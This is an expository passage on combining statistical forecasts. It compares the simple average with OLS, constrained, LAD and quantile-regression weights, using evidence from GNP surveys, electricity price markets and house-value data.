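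The forecaster cannot use this correlation, because the errors that overlap with the new forecast are not yet known. The latest known four-quarter error is for the forecast made a year ago, which covers none of the quarters ahead. The overlap still matters for the standard errors of the weights, which have to allow for correlation between errors up to three quarters apart.

Liu and Vasnev's results for longer horizons fit this account. They corrected the average forecast of the whole survey from 1969 to 2025, leaving out the pandemic years 2020 to 2022. For real GDP, correcting by the best fixed fraction lowered the root MSE by 15% at one quarter ahead, 7% at two, 4% at three and 1% at four.

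Even the gain at one quarter mostly can't be achieved in practice. When the survey's members forecast the next quarter, the statistics office has not yet published the figure for the current one, so the latest error is unknown. Liu and Vasnev tried two alternatives. One estimates the missing error by substituting the members' average forecast of the current quarter for the outcome. The other uses the latest known error, which is a quarter older. The table shows the root MSE after adding back half of each, relative to that of the uncorrected average. The figures for consumer prices start in 1981.

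| Series | Latest error, not yet known | Estimate of the latest error | Latest error already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

When the correction used information that the forecaster could have had, it improved only the unemployment forecasts, and only by 5%. Correcting by half of the older error was too much for every series, and even the best fraction improved the unemployment forecasts by 1%. The large gains for the six forecasters also depend on an error that nobody knew at the time. A correction is more promising where the outcome is known before the next forecast, as with daily temperatures or day-ahead electricity prices.

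## Unstable weights and the cost of estimating them

Correlation between the individual forecasts makes their weights hard to estimate. A regression on several forecasts that mostly agree may give one a weight of 2 and another a weight of −1, then nearly reverse the two when it is re-estimated with a few more periods of data. Statisticians call this "bouncing betas", after the usual symbol for a regression coefficient.

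### Why forecasts of the same quantity look alike

Forecasters of the same quantity have much the same information, and none of them can foresee a surprise. Chan, Stock and Watson (1999), in *A dynamic factor model framework for forecast combination*, and Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, describe this with similar models. The simpler version is

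outcome = μ + ε

forecast i = μ + uᵢ

where μ is the best forecast that anyone could make, ε is the shock that nobody could foresee, and uᵢ is the forecaster's own mistake. The forecasts move together because they all contain μ. Their errors, ε − uᵢ, move together because they all contain ε. If the shock has a variance of 1 and each forecaster's own mistake has an independent variance of 0.02, the errors have a correlation of 0.98, and two forecasts typically differ by only 0.2.

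Real errors are often nearly as correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, studied quarterly forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) from the econometric models of Wharton Econometrics, Chase Econometrics, Data Resources (DRI) and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). All 48 correlations between pairs of models' errors, for two series and four horizons, lay between 0.82 and 0.96. Elliott found only one pair with negatively correlated errors among 1,229 pairs of participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

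### How far the weights swing

Take two forecasts whose weights sum to one, so that the regression has a single coefficient, λ. If the errors are independent over time, the standard error of its OLS estimate is

σ / √(Σdₜ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the combined error and dₜ is the gap between the two forecasts in period t. With 50 periods and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.14 if the typical gap is 1, and 0.71 if the typical gap is 0.2. In the second case, if the best weight is one half, about one estimate in three will be below −0.21 or above 1.21. Reducing the standard error to 0.14 again would take 1,250 periods.

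Successive estimates of the weights share most of their data, so a chart of them can show long, smooth swings even if the best weights never change.

The combined forecast is much steadier than the weights. An error in λ changes the combined forecast by that error times the current gap between the forecasts. This is 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.14 when the forecasts nearly agree and 0.14 × 1 = 0.14 when they don't. When the forecasts are close, the best weight is hard to find, but the choice of weight also matters less.

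This protection fails when the forecasts suddenly diverge. If two forecasts that usually differ by 0.2 differ by 2 at the start of a recession, the same error in the weight moves the combined forecast by 1.4, more than the typical size of the shock.

Clemen and Winkler give four extreme examples, with weights that sum to one and only five quarters of data. The table shows growth in percent at an annual rate and includes the simple average.

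| Case | Forecasts (Wharton, Chase, DRI, BEA) | Weights | Combined forecast | Simple average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5, 8.9, 8.2, 12.4 | −0.59, 1.43, −2.00, 2.16 | 16.4 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 12.5, 8.9, 9.0, 12.3 | −1.62, 5.98, −0.91, −2.46 | −5.2 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 7.6, 5.8, 6.2, −1.1 | −3.00, −0.45, 6.72, −2.27 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 8.5, 7.4, 3.3, 7.6 | −2.36, 0.12, 3.36, −0.11 | −9.0 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

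In the last case, three models forecast growth of about 8% and DRI forecast 3.3%. The five-quarter record had given DRI a weight of 3.36, so the combined forecast was a severe recession that none of the models had predicted.

### What estimation costs on new data

The earlier rule that each estimated coefficient adds about V/T to the MSE, where V is the error variance with the best weights, holds only when the record of T periods is long. Each coefficient adds more when the record is short. *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2011) shows that, with normally distributed predictors and no constant, estimating k coefficients raises the MSE on new data by exactly the fraction k/(T − k − 1).

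Adding a constant has two effects. The regression now works with deviations from averages, which uses up one period, so the fraction becomes k/(T − k − 2). The averages are themselves estimates, which multiplies the whole MSE by 1 + 1/T. For k weights and a constant, the MSE therefore grows by the factor

(1 + 1/T)(T − 2) / (T − k − 2)

With 20 periods and four forecasts, this is 1.05 × 18/14 = 1.35, compared with 1.25 under the rule of V/T per coefficient. The table shows the increase in MSE for other cases.

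| Forecasts combined | 20 periods | 40 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| 4 | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| 8 | 89% | 30% | 10% |
| 12 | 215% | 50% | 15% |

If the weights must sum to one and there is no constant, the increase is (k − 1)/(T − k), which is 19% for four forecasts and 20 periods.

The correlation between the forecasts does not appear in any of these formulas. Highly correlated forecasts make the individual weights meaningless, but with normal data they do not increase the average error added by estimating the weights. With heavy-tailed data they can, because forecasts that usually agree can occasionally be far apart. This is how the free weights failed badly in Zou and colleagues' simulations with heavy-tailed predictors.

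High correlation does reduce the possible gain from weighting. If the shock again has a variance of 1, and the two forecasters' own mistakes have variances of 0.03 and 0.01, the best weights are 1/4 and 3/4. They give an MSE of 1.0075, compared with 1.01 for the simple average. Estimated weights would need more than 405 periods, about a century of quarterly data, to beat the simple average. The shock makes the difference between the forecasters hard to detect, but it also means that the difference has little effect on the MSE. Elliott makes a similar point elsewhere, that researchers may estimate weights that seem to exploit the correlations and then find that the gain is negligible.

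### Contests between estimated weights and the simple average

The simple average did well long before anyone had a theory of why. Clemen notes that Zarnowitz commented in 1967 on the superiority of an average of several GNP forecasts. Stock and Watson later named the pattern the forecast combination puzzle, in a 2004 paper according to Liu and Vasnev. The puzzle is that simple combinations keep beating methods that are better in theory.

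Clemen and Winkler's study is a clear early example. They had 45 or 46 quarters of forecasts, from 1971 to 1982, of single-quarter growth in nominal and real GNP, one to four quarters ahead. They re-estimated the weights every quarter on the preceding 20 quarters and compared all the methods on the same later quarters. The table gives the MSE.

| Series and horizon in quarters | Simple average | Weights from error variances only | Weights summing to one (Method B) | Free weights, no constant (Method A) | Free weights with a constant (Method C) |
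|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, 1 | 18.17 | 18.37 | 25.28 | 27.03 | 30.65 |
| Nominal, 2 | 31.94 | 31.77 | 34.64 | 35.84 | 42.54 |
| Nominal, 3 | 43.76 | 43.10 | 42.19 | 41.90 | 42.63 |
| Nominal, 4 | 47.91 | 50.94 | 76.54 | 55.51 | 45.04 |
| Real, 1 | 11.25 | 11.15 | 13.74 | 14.97 | 18.73 |
| Real, 2 | 17.77 | 17.78 | 19.59 | 18.30 | 21.38 |
| Real, 3 | 21.85 | 21.88 | 27.09 | 25.06 | 26.54 |
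| Real, 4 | 22.30 | 23.36 | 30.99 | 27.85 | 28.63 |

Method C had a lower MSE than the simple average in two of the eight rows, and Methods A and B in one each. Across the rows, the MSE averaged 29% above that of the simple average for Method C, 19% for Method A and 25% for Method B. The formulas predict increases of 35%, 27% and 19%, respectively, over the best weights, so estimation error alone could account for most of the result. The forecasts also had little bias for a constant to remove. None of the 32 average errors was significantly different from zero, and correcting the forecasts for them made the combined forecasts slightly worse.

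Limiting the combined forecast to the range of the individual forecasts lowered Method B's MSE by 7% on average, but replacing Method B with the simple average lowered it by 18%. Clemen and Winkler also tried one rule that gave all the weight to the model with the smallest latest error and another that gave it all to the model with the largest. Both rules beat the OLS methods overall, and the second did almost as well as the first, which suggests that a forecaster could learn very little from recent performance about which model to trust.

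The column of weights from error variances only is the most useful for practice. These weights treat every covariance as zero, so each is proportional to the inverse of that forecast's error variance. The assumption is plainly false for these models, but the MSE was almost the same as the simple average's. Ignoring the covariances makes the weights far more stable. For two equally accurate forecasts with an error correlation of 0.98 and 50 periods, the standard error of the weight is about 0.014, compared with 0.7 for OLS. The bias can also be small. In the earlier example with error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5, these weights give an error variance of 4.05, compared with 3.86 for the best weights and 4.75 for the simple average. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to estimation error. They also recommend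 ignoring the covariances, based on simulations and an approximation to the variance of the estimated weight.

Later comparisons give mostly consistent results for OLS, but less consistent results for restricted weights. Aksu and Gunter (1992) compared methods on 40 series, three macroeconomic and 37 from individual firms. The simple average and nonnegative weights almost always beat both free weights and weights that sum to one. Nonnegative weights were at least as accurate as the simple average, and weights summing to one beat free weights on average. Combining did not always improve on the individual forecasts.

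In Holden and Peel's study, the restricted weights that did better than free ones also beat the simple average, but not the best individual forecast. Terregrossa (2005), in *On the efficacy of constraints on the linear combination forecast model*, combined financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings growth with those from a statistical model, using only data available at the time. Method B generally did best. With two sources of forecasts, it has only one weight to estimate, so estimation adds close to the least possible error to the combined forecast.

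OLS has the most difficulty when there are many forecasts to combine. Chan and colleagues studied 215 monthly US economic series, with 49 forecasts of each. Their theory suggests that OLS is a poor choice with three or more forecasts, at least when the forecasters' own errors are large, because some estimator that shrinks the weights then has a lower expected loss whatever the best weights are. In their simulations, many methods improved greatly on OLS, especially when there were many forecasts.

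### How much the best weights can gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights gain little over equal ones. Elliott calculated the largest possible gain in 2011, assuming that all forecasts are equally accurate, that no errors are negatively correlated and that no best weight is negative. With three forecasts, the simple average does worst relative to the best weights when two forecasts have uncorrelated errors and the third's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. The best weights are then a half, a half and zero, and they cut the error variance to 1/2 of a single forecast's. The simple average cuts it to 5/9, which is 11% higher. With four forecasts, its error variance can be at most 25% higher than that of the best weights.

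Uncorrelated errors are unrealistic because they rule out shared shocks. If the two useful forecasts have an error correlation of 0.4, which is low for the survey, the limit for three forecasts falls below 5%. Estimated weights that sum to one would then need more than 45 quarters to beat the simple average, even in the most favorable case.

Elliott and Liao extended the calculation by drawing correlations at random under the same three conditions, with a shared shock as large as the forecasters' individual errors. The gain from the best weights was below 5% in the vast majority of draws. With seven forecasts, nearly all the gains were smaller than the loss from estimating the weights over 100 periods, and 90% were smaller than the loss over 200 periods.

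They also simulated the comparison with 100 past periods. The table gives the average MSE for seven forecasts when the shock and each forecaster's own errors have a variance of 1.

| Correlations between the forecasters' own mistakes | Best weights, if known | Estimated weights summing to one | Simple average | Best subset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no negative best weights | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
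| Six uncorrelated, the seventh redundant | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.183 | 1.232 |
| Random, negative best weights possible | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |
| Two uncorrelated, the other five nearly identical | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 |

The formula (k − 1)/(T − k) gives a 6.5% loss from estimating the weights, and the estimated weights are almost exactly 6.5% worse than the best weights in every row. Whether they beat the simple average therefore depends on how well the simple average performs, which varies much more. The simple average does better than the estimated weights when the forecasts are roughly interchangeable, and worse when some should have negative weights or when a group of near-copies together gets more weight than the forecasts with independent information.

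The last column uses a method that Elliott proposed in 2011. The forecaster averages every possible subset of the forecasts and chooses the subset whose average had the lowest past MSE. Elliott and Liao use subsets of at least three forecasts. The method handles near-copies much better than OLS because it can discard them without estimating any weights, but it is less accurate than the simple average when there is nothing to discard.

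The length of the record matters in the survey data. In Elliott's groups of three forecasters, which had as few as 15 quarters in common, the simple average beat estimated weights in 64% of the groups. Estimated weights were the worst of the three methods in 59% of the groups, while the best subset average was the worst in only 12%. Elliott and Liao formed 6,648 groups with more than 40 quarters in common, using data from 1968 to 2019, and the simple average won in only about half. Longer records are the most likely reason for the difference, although the two studies also cover different years.

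### Weights that really change

The best weights can also change, for instance when a forecaster improves a model or a new policy alters the economy. As Elliott and Liao point out, a regression on the whole record then estimates an average of the past weights. If the best weight on a forecast was 0.8 in the first half of the record and 0.2 in the second, OLS gives about 0.5. Estimating the weights therefore adds estimation error but produces a forecast close to the simple average. Elliott and Liao cite Kang's *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* (1986) for the simplest response, using the simple average from the start.

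Another response is to estimate the weights on recent data only. Suppose that the best weight for two forecasts moves by a random step with variance q each period, and let D be the average squared gap between the forecasts. Using the latest n periods adds roughly

V/n + Dqn/3

to the MSE. The first term is the estimation error, which falls as the window lengthens, and the second is the cost of using outdated weights, which rises. The sum is smallest when n = √(3V/(Dq)).

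With V and D equal to 1 and a typical step of 0.1, the best window is 17 periods, and its MSE is 12% higher than if the weights were known. The simple average does better if the best weight is within 0.34 of one half. If the typical gap between the forecasts is only 0.2, the best window is 87 periods, and the simple average does better unless the best weight is below −0.26 or above 1.26. Drifting weights therefore justify repeated estimation only if the forecasts differ substantially and the drift is large.

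Clemen and Winkler found little benefit from relying more on recent data. Reducing the window from 20 quarters to 15, 10 or 5 brought minor improvements in some cases and losses in others. When they kept all 20 quarters but counted each one 1.1 times as heavily as the one before, the MAE fell by 2.2%, while a factor of 1.8 raised it by 23.4%. With a factor of 1.8, the 20 quarters carry about as much information as 3.5 equally weighted ones, too few to estimate three weights reliably.

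Researchers have also modelled the changes directly. Wang and colleagues describe several versions:

- Diebold and Pauly (1987) let the weights follow a smooth curve over time or vary randomly, and also used least squares that favours recent periods.
- Deutsch, Granger and Teräsvirta (1994) let the weights switch between regimes, either at once or gradually.
- Terui and van Dijk (2002) treated the weights as a random walk and updated them after each new outcome.

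Diebold and Pauly's numerical examples showed large gains from time-varying weights, but they built structural changes into those examples.

Chen and Maung (2020), in *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data*, assume only that the weights change smoothly over time, and estimate them at each date by a regression on nearby periods. They choose how many nearby periods to include by testing how well each choice predicts each past period from the others. Doubling the length of the record cuts the extra MSE from estimation by about 43% with their method, compared with 50% with constant weights. In simulations with structural changes, their weights outperform the existing methods, and they report good results for inflation and for the return on shares over safe assets.

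Another approach updates each model's weight according to its past losses and ignores the covariances. *From Many Models, One* (2025) applies this to macroeconomic forecasts. Its theory bounds how far the total loss can exceed that of the best single model, without assuming unbiased forecasts. This guards against a bad choice of model but does not guarantee an improvement on the simple average, which, according to the paper, often works better in applications.

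### Where estimated weights win

Estimated weights are most likely to beat equal weights when there are few forecasts, a long record and lasting differences in accuracy between the forecasters. *Nonnegativity Restricted Least Squares combinations* found that nonnegative weights were more efficient than equal weights only in large samples. Clemen and Winkler, whose four models were about equally good, expected regression weights to do better where some forecasters were consistently more accurate than others.

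Simple weights based on accuracy can work with less data. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a paper also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights, two of which beat the simple average. According to Wang and colleagues, the methods that left out correlations did better than those that used them.

A forecaster with many series can also use all of them together to estimate the weights. In the M4 competition, which compared methods on 100,000 time series, the top three entries all drew on information from the whole collection. The second-place entry, by Montero-Manso and colleagues, used the collection to learn how the weights on nine standard models should depend on 42 features of a series, so it did not have to estimate nine weights from each short record. Simple methods remained competitive, with an equal-weight combination third on the yearly series and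 the median of four simple models sixth overall.

*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated series instead of a collection of real ones. The series come from a mixture of ARIMA and exponential smoothing models, for which the true answer is known, and the network learns to produce the combined forecast directly. Simulation can supply as many training series as needed, but the learned weights suit real data only if real series behave like the simulated ones.

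## Outliers and price spikes: how LAD has performed

Errors in estimating the weights make a combined forecast less accurate, and LAD estimates the weights more precisely than OLS only if large errors are common. Day-ahead electricity prices, which spike because power is hard to store, are therefore the natural test. Weron (2016), in *Advances in forecasting of wholesale electricity prices*, adds that some power stations are slow to shut down and restart, and that prices can fall below zero. The market sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day at once, so a forecaster who misses a spike in one hour cannot correct the forecasts for later hours.

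### The test on three markets

Nowotarski and colleagues backtested LAD weights on day-ahead prices from three large markets in Europe and the United States. They compared seven ways of averaging forecasts, including the simple average, OLS, LAD, CLS and Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its estimated probability of being correct. They also tested a scheme that selected a single model instead of averaging.

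Their twelve individual models were of six types, each with and without an outside predictor such as temperature. All twelve extrapolate from past prices, but they treat spikes differently. One type is a plain autoregression, and another is the same model fitted after replacing the spikes with less extreme prices. Threshold models switch between two sets of coefficients, depending for example on whether yesterday's prices were higher than those of a week before. Jump diffusions treat a spike as a random jump, after which the price drifts back to normal. The other two types do not assume normally distributed errors.

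Bordignon, Bunn and colleagues used a backtest on British day-ahead prices to examine whether combining forecasts adds little when the individual models already allow for spikes. Nowotarski and Weron count their work among three early studies that support combining.

Combining also improved accuracy in the three-market study, though not equally in every market and period. OLS and Bayesian model averaging were unsuitable. The simple average did well against schemes with estimated weights, but only where no single model consistently beat the others. CLS was a compromise that coped better with a dominant model, and its forecasts were on average more accurate than those of the individual models. In the study's working version, *An empirical comparison of alternate schemes for combining electricity spot price forecasts*, Nowotarski, Raviv and colleagues (2013) had called the simple average a viable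 and robust alternative to estimated weights, without the later condition that no single model dominates.

LAD's place in this ranking is less clear. The published abstract does not list it among either the unsuitable or the recommended schemes. Nowotarski and Weron, two of the four authors, wrote at the end of 2013 that LAD and the simple average had proved "robust and accurate" in the study, and chose them for their next test. LAD evidently did better than OLS, but Nowotarski and Weron did not claim that it beat CLS or the simple average.

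### How far one spike moves the combined forecast

A short calculation shows why OLS has trouble with these prices, and when LAD helps. Take two forecasts whose weights sum to one, with gaps of similar size on each of T past days, and add one spike that the combined forecast missed by an amount e. On an ordinary day, the OLS combined forecast then moves by about

e / T

and the LAD combined forecast by about

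1 / (2hT)

where h is again the height of the errors' density at the median. If ordinary errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the LAD figure is 1.25σ/T, whatever the size of the spike. Suppose that σ is $8 and that the combined forecast missed the spike by $200. LAD weights then respond to the spike about as much as OLS weights would to a miss of $10.

| Past days in the record | Change in an ordinary day's forecast, OLS | Change in an ordinary day's forecast, LAD |
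|---|---|---|
| 28 | $7.14 | $0.36 |
| 224 | $0.89 | $0.04 |
| 728 | $0.27 | $0.01 |

The spike raises the MSE of the OLS combined forecast on ordinary days by about 80% with 28 days of data but by only about 1% with 224 days, so LAD has very little to improve in the longer sample.

The problem returns when more forecasts are combined. With twelve free weights, the typical change is about √12, or 3.5, times as large, so a single spike in 224 days raises the MSE by 15%. With a rolling window, the weights also jump when the spike enters the window and jump back when it leaves.

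Restricting the weights gives some of the same protection as LAD. In the earlier five-day example, the spike drove the OLS weight on forecast 1 to 1.62. Suppose the two forecasts for the sixth day are again 42 and 40, and the price is 41.30. The absolute error is 1.94 for OLS, 0.70 for CLS, 0.30 for the simple average and 0.10 for LAD. CLS still minimises squared errors, but the limits on its weights remove most of the spike's effect.

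A forecaster can also reduce the effect of price spikes before combining forecasts. Replacing the fifth day's price of 51 with 42 gives an OLS weight of 0.72, close to LAD's 0.70. Taking logarithms works similarly. If the combined forecast is $40 and the price is $400, the error is 45 times an ordinary error of $8. In logarithms, it is only about 12 times the ordinary error. Nowotarski and Weron fitted their individual models to log prices, as many electricity forecasters do, so they had some protection against spikes before they chose a loss function.

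### LAD against CLS in the Nordic market

Weron reports a test of three ways to combine the same forecasts, LAD, CLS and the simple average. The forecasts came from six models of hourly prices on Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange, and the test covered the thirty weeks from June to December 2013. The score is the weekly-weighted MAE, the average absolute error over a week as a percentage of that week's average price.

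| Forecast | Average weekly error | Standard deviation across weeks | Weeks in which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 5.03 | 3.40 | 1 |
| Threshold autoregression | 5.07 | 3.53 | 3 |
| Semiparametric autoregression | 4.77 | 3.26 | 4 |
| Jump diffusion | 4.98 | 3.17 | 1 |
| Neural network | 4.88 | 1.62 | 2 |
| Factor model | 5.36 | 3.17 | 4 |
| Simple average | 4.47 | 2.87 | 8 |
| CLS | 4.29 | 1.88 | 6 |
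| LAD | 4.92 | 2.41 | 1 |

LAD's average error was 10% higher than that of the simple average and 15% higher than that of CLS. It beat four of the six individual models, but not the semiparametric autoregression or the neural network, and it was the best method in only one week. The scoring rule cannot explain LAD's poor results, because it measures absolute errors, which LAD minimises and CLS does not.

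The short record probably explains part of LAD's shortfall of 10% to 15%, since the combined forecasts began after only four weeks of individual forecasts. If Weron estimated separate, unconstrained LAD weights for each hour, as Nowotarski and Weron did in their New Jersey test, the first weights came from 28 past days. With normal errors, estimating six weights from 28 days raises the MAE by about 13% for OLS and roughly 20% for LAD. If the record grew week by week, the average increase over the thirty weeks would be about 4% for OLS and 6% for LAD. LAD's shortfall lies between the 6% estimated for a growing record and the 20% estimated for a fixed four-week window.

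The Nord Pool market was also calm, with prices below €150 per megawatt-hour throughout the data, while prices in the New Jersey data reached several hundred dollars. Because there were few spikes, LAD's robustness to them did little to make up for its lower efficiency.

The neural network may explain why CLS did so well. Its weekly errors varied about half as much as those of the other models, so it probably stayed fairly accurate in weeks when they had large errors. CLS could give it more weight, while the simple average always gave it one sixth. This would fit the finding from the three markets that equal weights do less well when one model stands out.

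CLS and LAD differ in both their loss function and their restrictions. The result suggests that the restrictions mattered more, at least for this market and length of record, but Weron did not include OLS with free weights or LAD with the CLS restrictions, which would have separated the two effects more cleanly. The test also covered only thirty weeks. The standard error of each average is between 0.3 and 0.5 for the three combined forecasts, although the comparison between them is somewhat more precise because all three were evaluated on the same weeks.

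### How much the score can favour LAD

Scoring by absolute error favours LAD because LAD estimates the median, but the advantage depends on how skewed the prices are. If the errors of the log price are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the mean price is exp(s²/2) times the median price. Forecasting the median instead of the mean then lowers the MAE by a proportion of about s²/8 and raises the MSE by a proportion of about s²/4.

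| s | Reduction in MAE from forecasting the median | Increase in MSE from forecasting the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 6.3% |

An average absolute error of 5%, as on Nord Pool, corresponds to an s of about 0.06, so LAD gained almost no advantage in the score there from targeting the median. In a market with frequent spikes, the real errors are more skewed than this calculation assumes, and the advantage can be much larger, as in the earlier example with prices of 40 and 240.

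The individual models also complicate the comparison. A model of the log price usually forecasts the mean log price, and exponentiating that forecast gives roughly the median price. LAD can combine such forecasts with weights that sum to about one, but OLS needs a larger sum or a constant to reach the mean price. Restricting the weights to sum to one without including a constant would prevent this adjustment.

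Some electricity studies use squared errors instead. Raviv, Bouwman and van Dijk scored forecasts of the daily average price by the root MSE, which one spike can dominate. Models that used the separate hourly prices had a root MSE up to 16% lower than models of the daily average alone. Because the hourly models have many coefficients, the researchers recommended shrinkage and forecast combination to limit overfitting.

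### Prediction intervals in New Jersey

Nowotarski and Weron tested LAD's prediction intervals in a market with real price spikes. They used the same twelve models as the three-market study and estimated the LAD weights from all the days since February 2011. In the earlier table, LAD's coverage was slightly closer to both the 50% and the 90% target than the simple average's was.

The test covered 2,736 hourly prices, so the differences amount to 62 prices for the 50% intervals and 22 for the 90% intervals. Prices in neighbouring hours tend to move together, so the evidence is weaker than 2,736 independent prices would provide.

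LAD also had the smaller median width, but its mean width was larger than the simple average's. The next table shows Nowotarski and Weron's mean widths in dollars, with the standard deviation of the widths in brackets.

| Method | Mean width, 50% interval | Mean width, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 8.63 (3.33) | 21.28 (8.29) |
| Autoregression without the normal assumption | 6.09 (2.64) | 20.73 (8.78) |
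| Simple average | 6.32 (2.89) | 25.73 (15.74) |
| LAD | 6.73 (3.66) | 26.20 (17.21) |
| Quantile regression averaging | 6.40 (3.78) | 21.10 (12.09) |

In a typical hour, LAD gave the narrower interval, but in some hours its interval was much wider. We would expect this because LAD fits ordinary days closely and lets the errors on spike days grow, which widens the intervals for the hours in which spikes occur. The simple average also had trouble in that part of the day, and its 90% intervals between hours 11 and 16 contained every price in the test.

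One individual model, the autoregression that does not assume normality, did better than both averages. Its 90% intervals were narrower on average, and its coverage was closer to the right level in the formal tests. Weron and a colleague had already recommended it in 2008 as the best of the twelve. Only quantile regression averaging beat it, which again suggests that it is hard to improve on a dominant model with a single set of weights.

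### House prices and company earnings

The comparison that best isolates the loss function uses house values rather than electricity data. Raviv demonstrates the ForecastCombinations package on the values of owner-occupied homes in 506 areas around Boston. He fitted six models, including a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network, to a random half of the areas. He estimated the weights on a random half of the rest, 126 areas, and tested the combined forecasts on the remaining 127. The errors are in thousands of dollars.

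| Forecast | Root MSE |
|---|---|
| LAD | 3.065 |
| OLS | 3.120 |
| CLS | 3.225 |
| Random forest, the best single model | 3.300 |
| Weights based on past MSE | 3.373 |
| Simple average | 3.859 |

OLS and LAD both have free weights and a constant here, so they differ only in the loss function. LAD had the lower mean squared error (MSE), even though OLS minimises squared error on the data used for estimation. With normal errors, estimating seven coefficients by LAD instead of OLS would raise the MSE by about 3%. LAD's MSE was 3.5% lower, which suggests heavy-tailed errors or luck.

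LAD's lead could well be luck. Over the 127 test areas, the two totals of squared errors differ by about 43. A single area would account for the whole difference if LAD missed its value by $8,800 and OLS by $11,000. Raviv notes that many other random splits gave qualitatively the same results, but does not report how often LAD came first.

The simple average did badly because it gave a sixth of the weight to a very poor model, the regression on principal components. That model had a root MSE of 9.55, while the other five had root MSEs between 3.30 and 4.08. CLS could give it zero weight. But CLS had no constant, and the large negative constants in the OLS and LAD regressions suggest that some of the forecasts were biased. Part of the gap between CLS and OLS may therefore come from the constant and not from the limits on the weights.

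The data also suit estimated weights unusually well. They are not a time series, and a random split ensures that the areas used for estimation resemble those used for testing, so the best weights cannot drift. Electricity prices are a time series, and the best weights for them can drift as weather and fuel costs change.

Company earnings also have outliers, because one write-off can turn a year's profit into a loss. John Guerard applied robust weighting to earnings forecasts in 1987. Robust weighting usually means fitting the regression repeatedly, each time giving less weight to the periods with the largest errors. Some versions ignore extreme periods altogether, which LAD never does. In the five-day example, a version that ignored the spike would give forecast 1 a weight of 0.65, exactly what OLS gave it on the four ordinary days. Guerard's method is related to LAD but not the same, so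 his results are not direct evidence about LAD weights.

The same caution applies to the success of L1 regression in *robust regression models for load forecasting*. The outliers there were data errors, which a forecaster wants to ignore, whereas price spikes are real prices that buyers have to pay.

### From LAD to quantile regression averaging

Electricity researchers have since concentrated on forecasting ranges and whole distributions, and have used the absolute-error criterion mostly as the median case of quantile regression averaging. Weron reports a Nord Pool test of this method over 26 weeks in 2013, using the same six types of model as before. Its 50% intervals contained 49.8% of the prices and its 90% intervals 89.3%. The semiparametric autoregression's intervals contained 61.9% and 96.4%, and were on average 24% and 38% wider. The accuracy of quantile regression averaging is surprising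 because the regressions began with only four weeks of data. That gives 28 prices for each hour, of which only one or two would lie below the 5% quantile.

Quantile regression averaging also did well in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014, whose price track had 287 contestants. Each entry had to forecast 99 quantiles of the price for every hour of the next day. Weron credits the method for Maciejowska and Nowotarski's second place and, to some extent, for the first place.

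LAD also helps with electricity demand, where spikes matter less. Sister forecasts come from models with the same structure but different choices of variables. In *Improving short term load forecast accuracy via combining sister forecasts*, Nowotarski, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared eleven ways of combining them, including four regressions. For quantiles, Weron reports that averaging eight sister forecasts by quantile regression gave a loss of 2.85, compared with 3.00 for the best individual model and 3.22 for the eight models taken separately. The loss is the quantile regression criterion averaged over 99 quantiles, so the combination is scored by the same criterion used to estimate it, as LAD combinations are when scored by MAE.

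With a large pool of models, the error from estimating the weights becomes a problem again. Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2014), in *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging*, had 32 models of British half-hourly prices and a rolling window of 184 days. By the earlier formula for OLS with normal data, estimating 32 weights and a constant would raise the MSE by 22%. They reduced the 32 forecasts to principal components, the weighted sums that capture as much as possible of the forecasts' joint movement, and used these as the predictors in the quantile regressions. A single component gave the best intervals, and by the same formula it would raise the MSE by only 1%.

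When the 32 forecasts mostly agree, their first principal component is close to their simple average, so at the median the method resembles a LAD regression of the price on that average, with a constant and one slope. Most of the gain in stability comes from fixing the forecasts' relative weights in advance, and the choice of loss function then affects little beyond the level and scale. For point forecasts, though, Maciejowska and colleagues got better results with more than one component.

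Uniejewski (2023) takes the reduction further. The pool consists of 650 forecasts from one model, each fitted to a past window of a different length, and combining them avoids having to pick one length. The method extracts the principal components of the pool and selects among them with the lasso, using information criteria to set the strength of the penalty. Uniejewski tested it on four European and American markets over almost two and a half years. The standard lasso minimises squared errors plus a penalty, so the protection comes from restricting the coefficients, not from an absolute-error criterion. In the thesis, Uniejewski also applies such penalties to quantile regression averaging, which combines the two kinds of protection.

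*Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* addresses another weakness that LAD shares, sudden jumps in the weights after small changes in the data. These jumps come from the kink at zero in the absolute-error criterion, and smoothing the criterion lets the weights change gradually.

Choosing models remains a problem for all these methods because no single model of electricity prices is reliably the best, as Nowotarski and Weron (2016) point out in *To combine or not to combine?*. *Some solutions to the a priori knowledge issue in the short-term electricity price forecasting* gives more weight to models that are harder to tell apart from the best one. The weights are based on p-values from a model confidence set, a statistical test that keeps every model whose past errors are not significantly worse than those of the best. These weights beat the simple average, constrained OLS and weights based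 on past root MSE. Dropping the models that fail the test before averaging did not lower the errors further.

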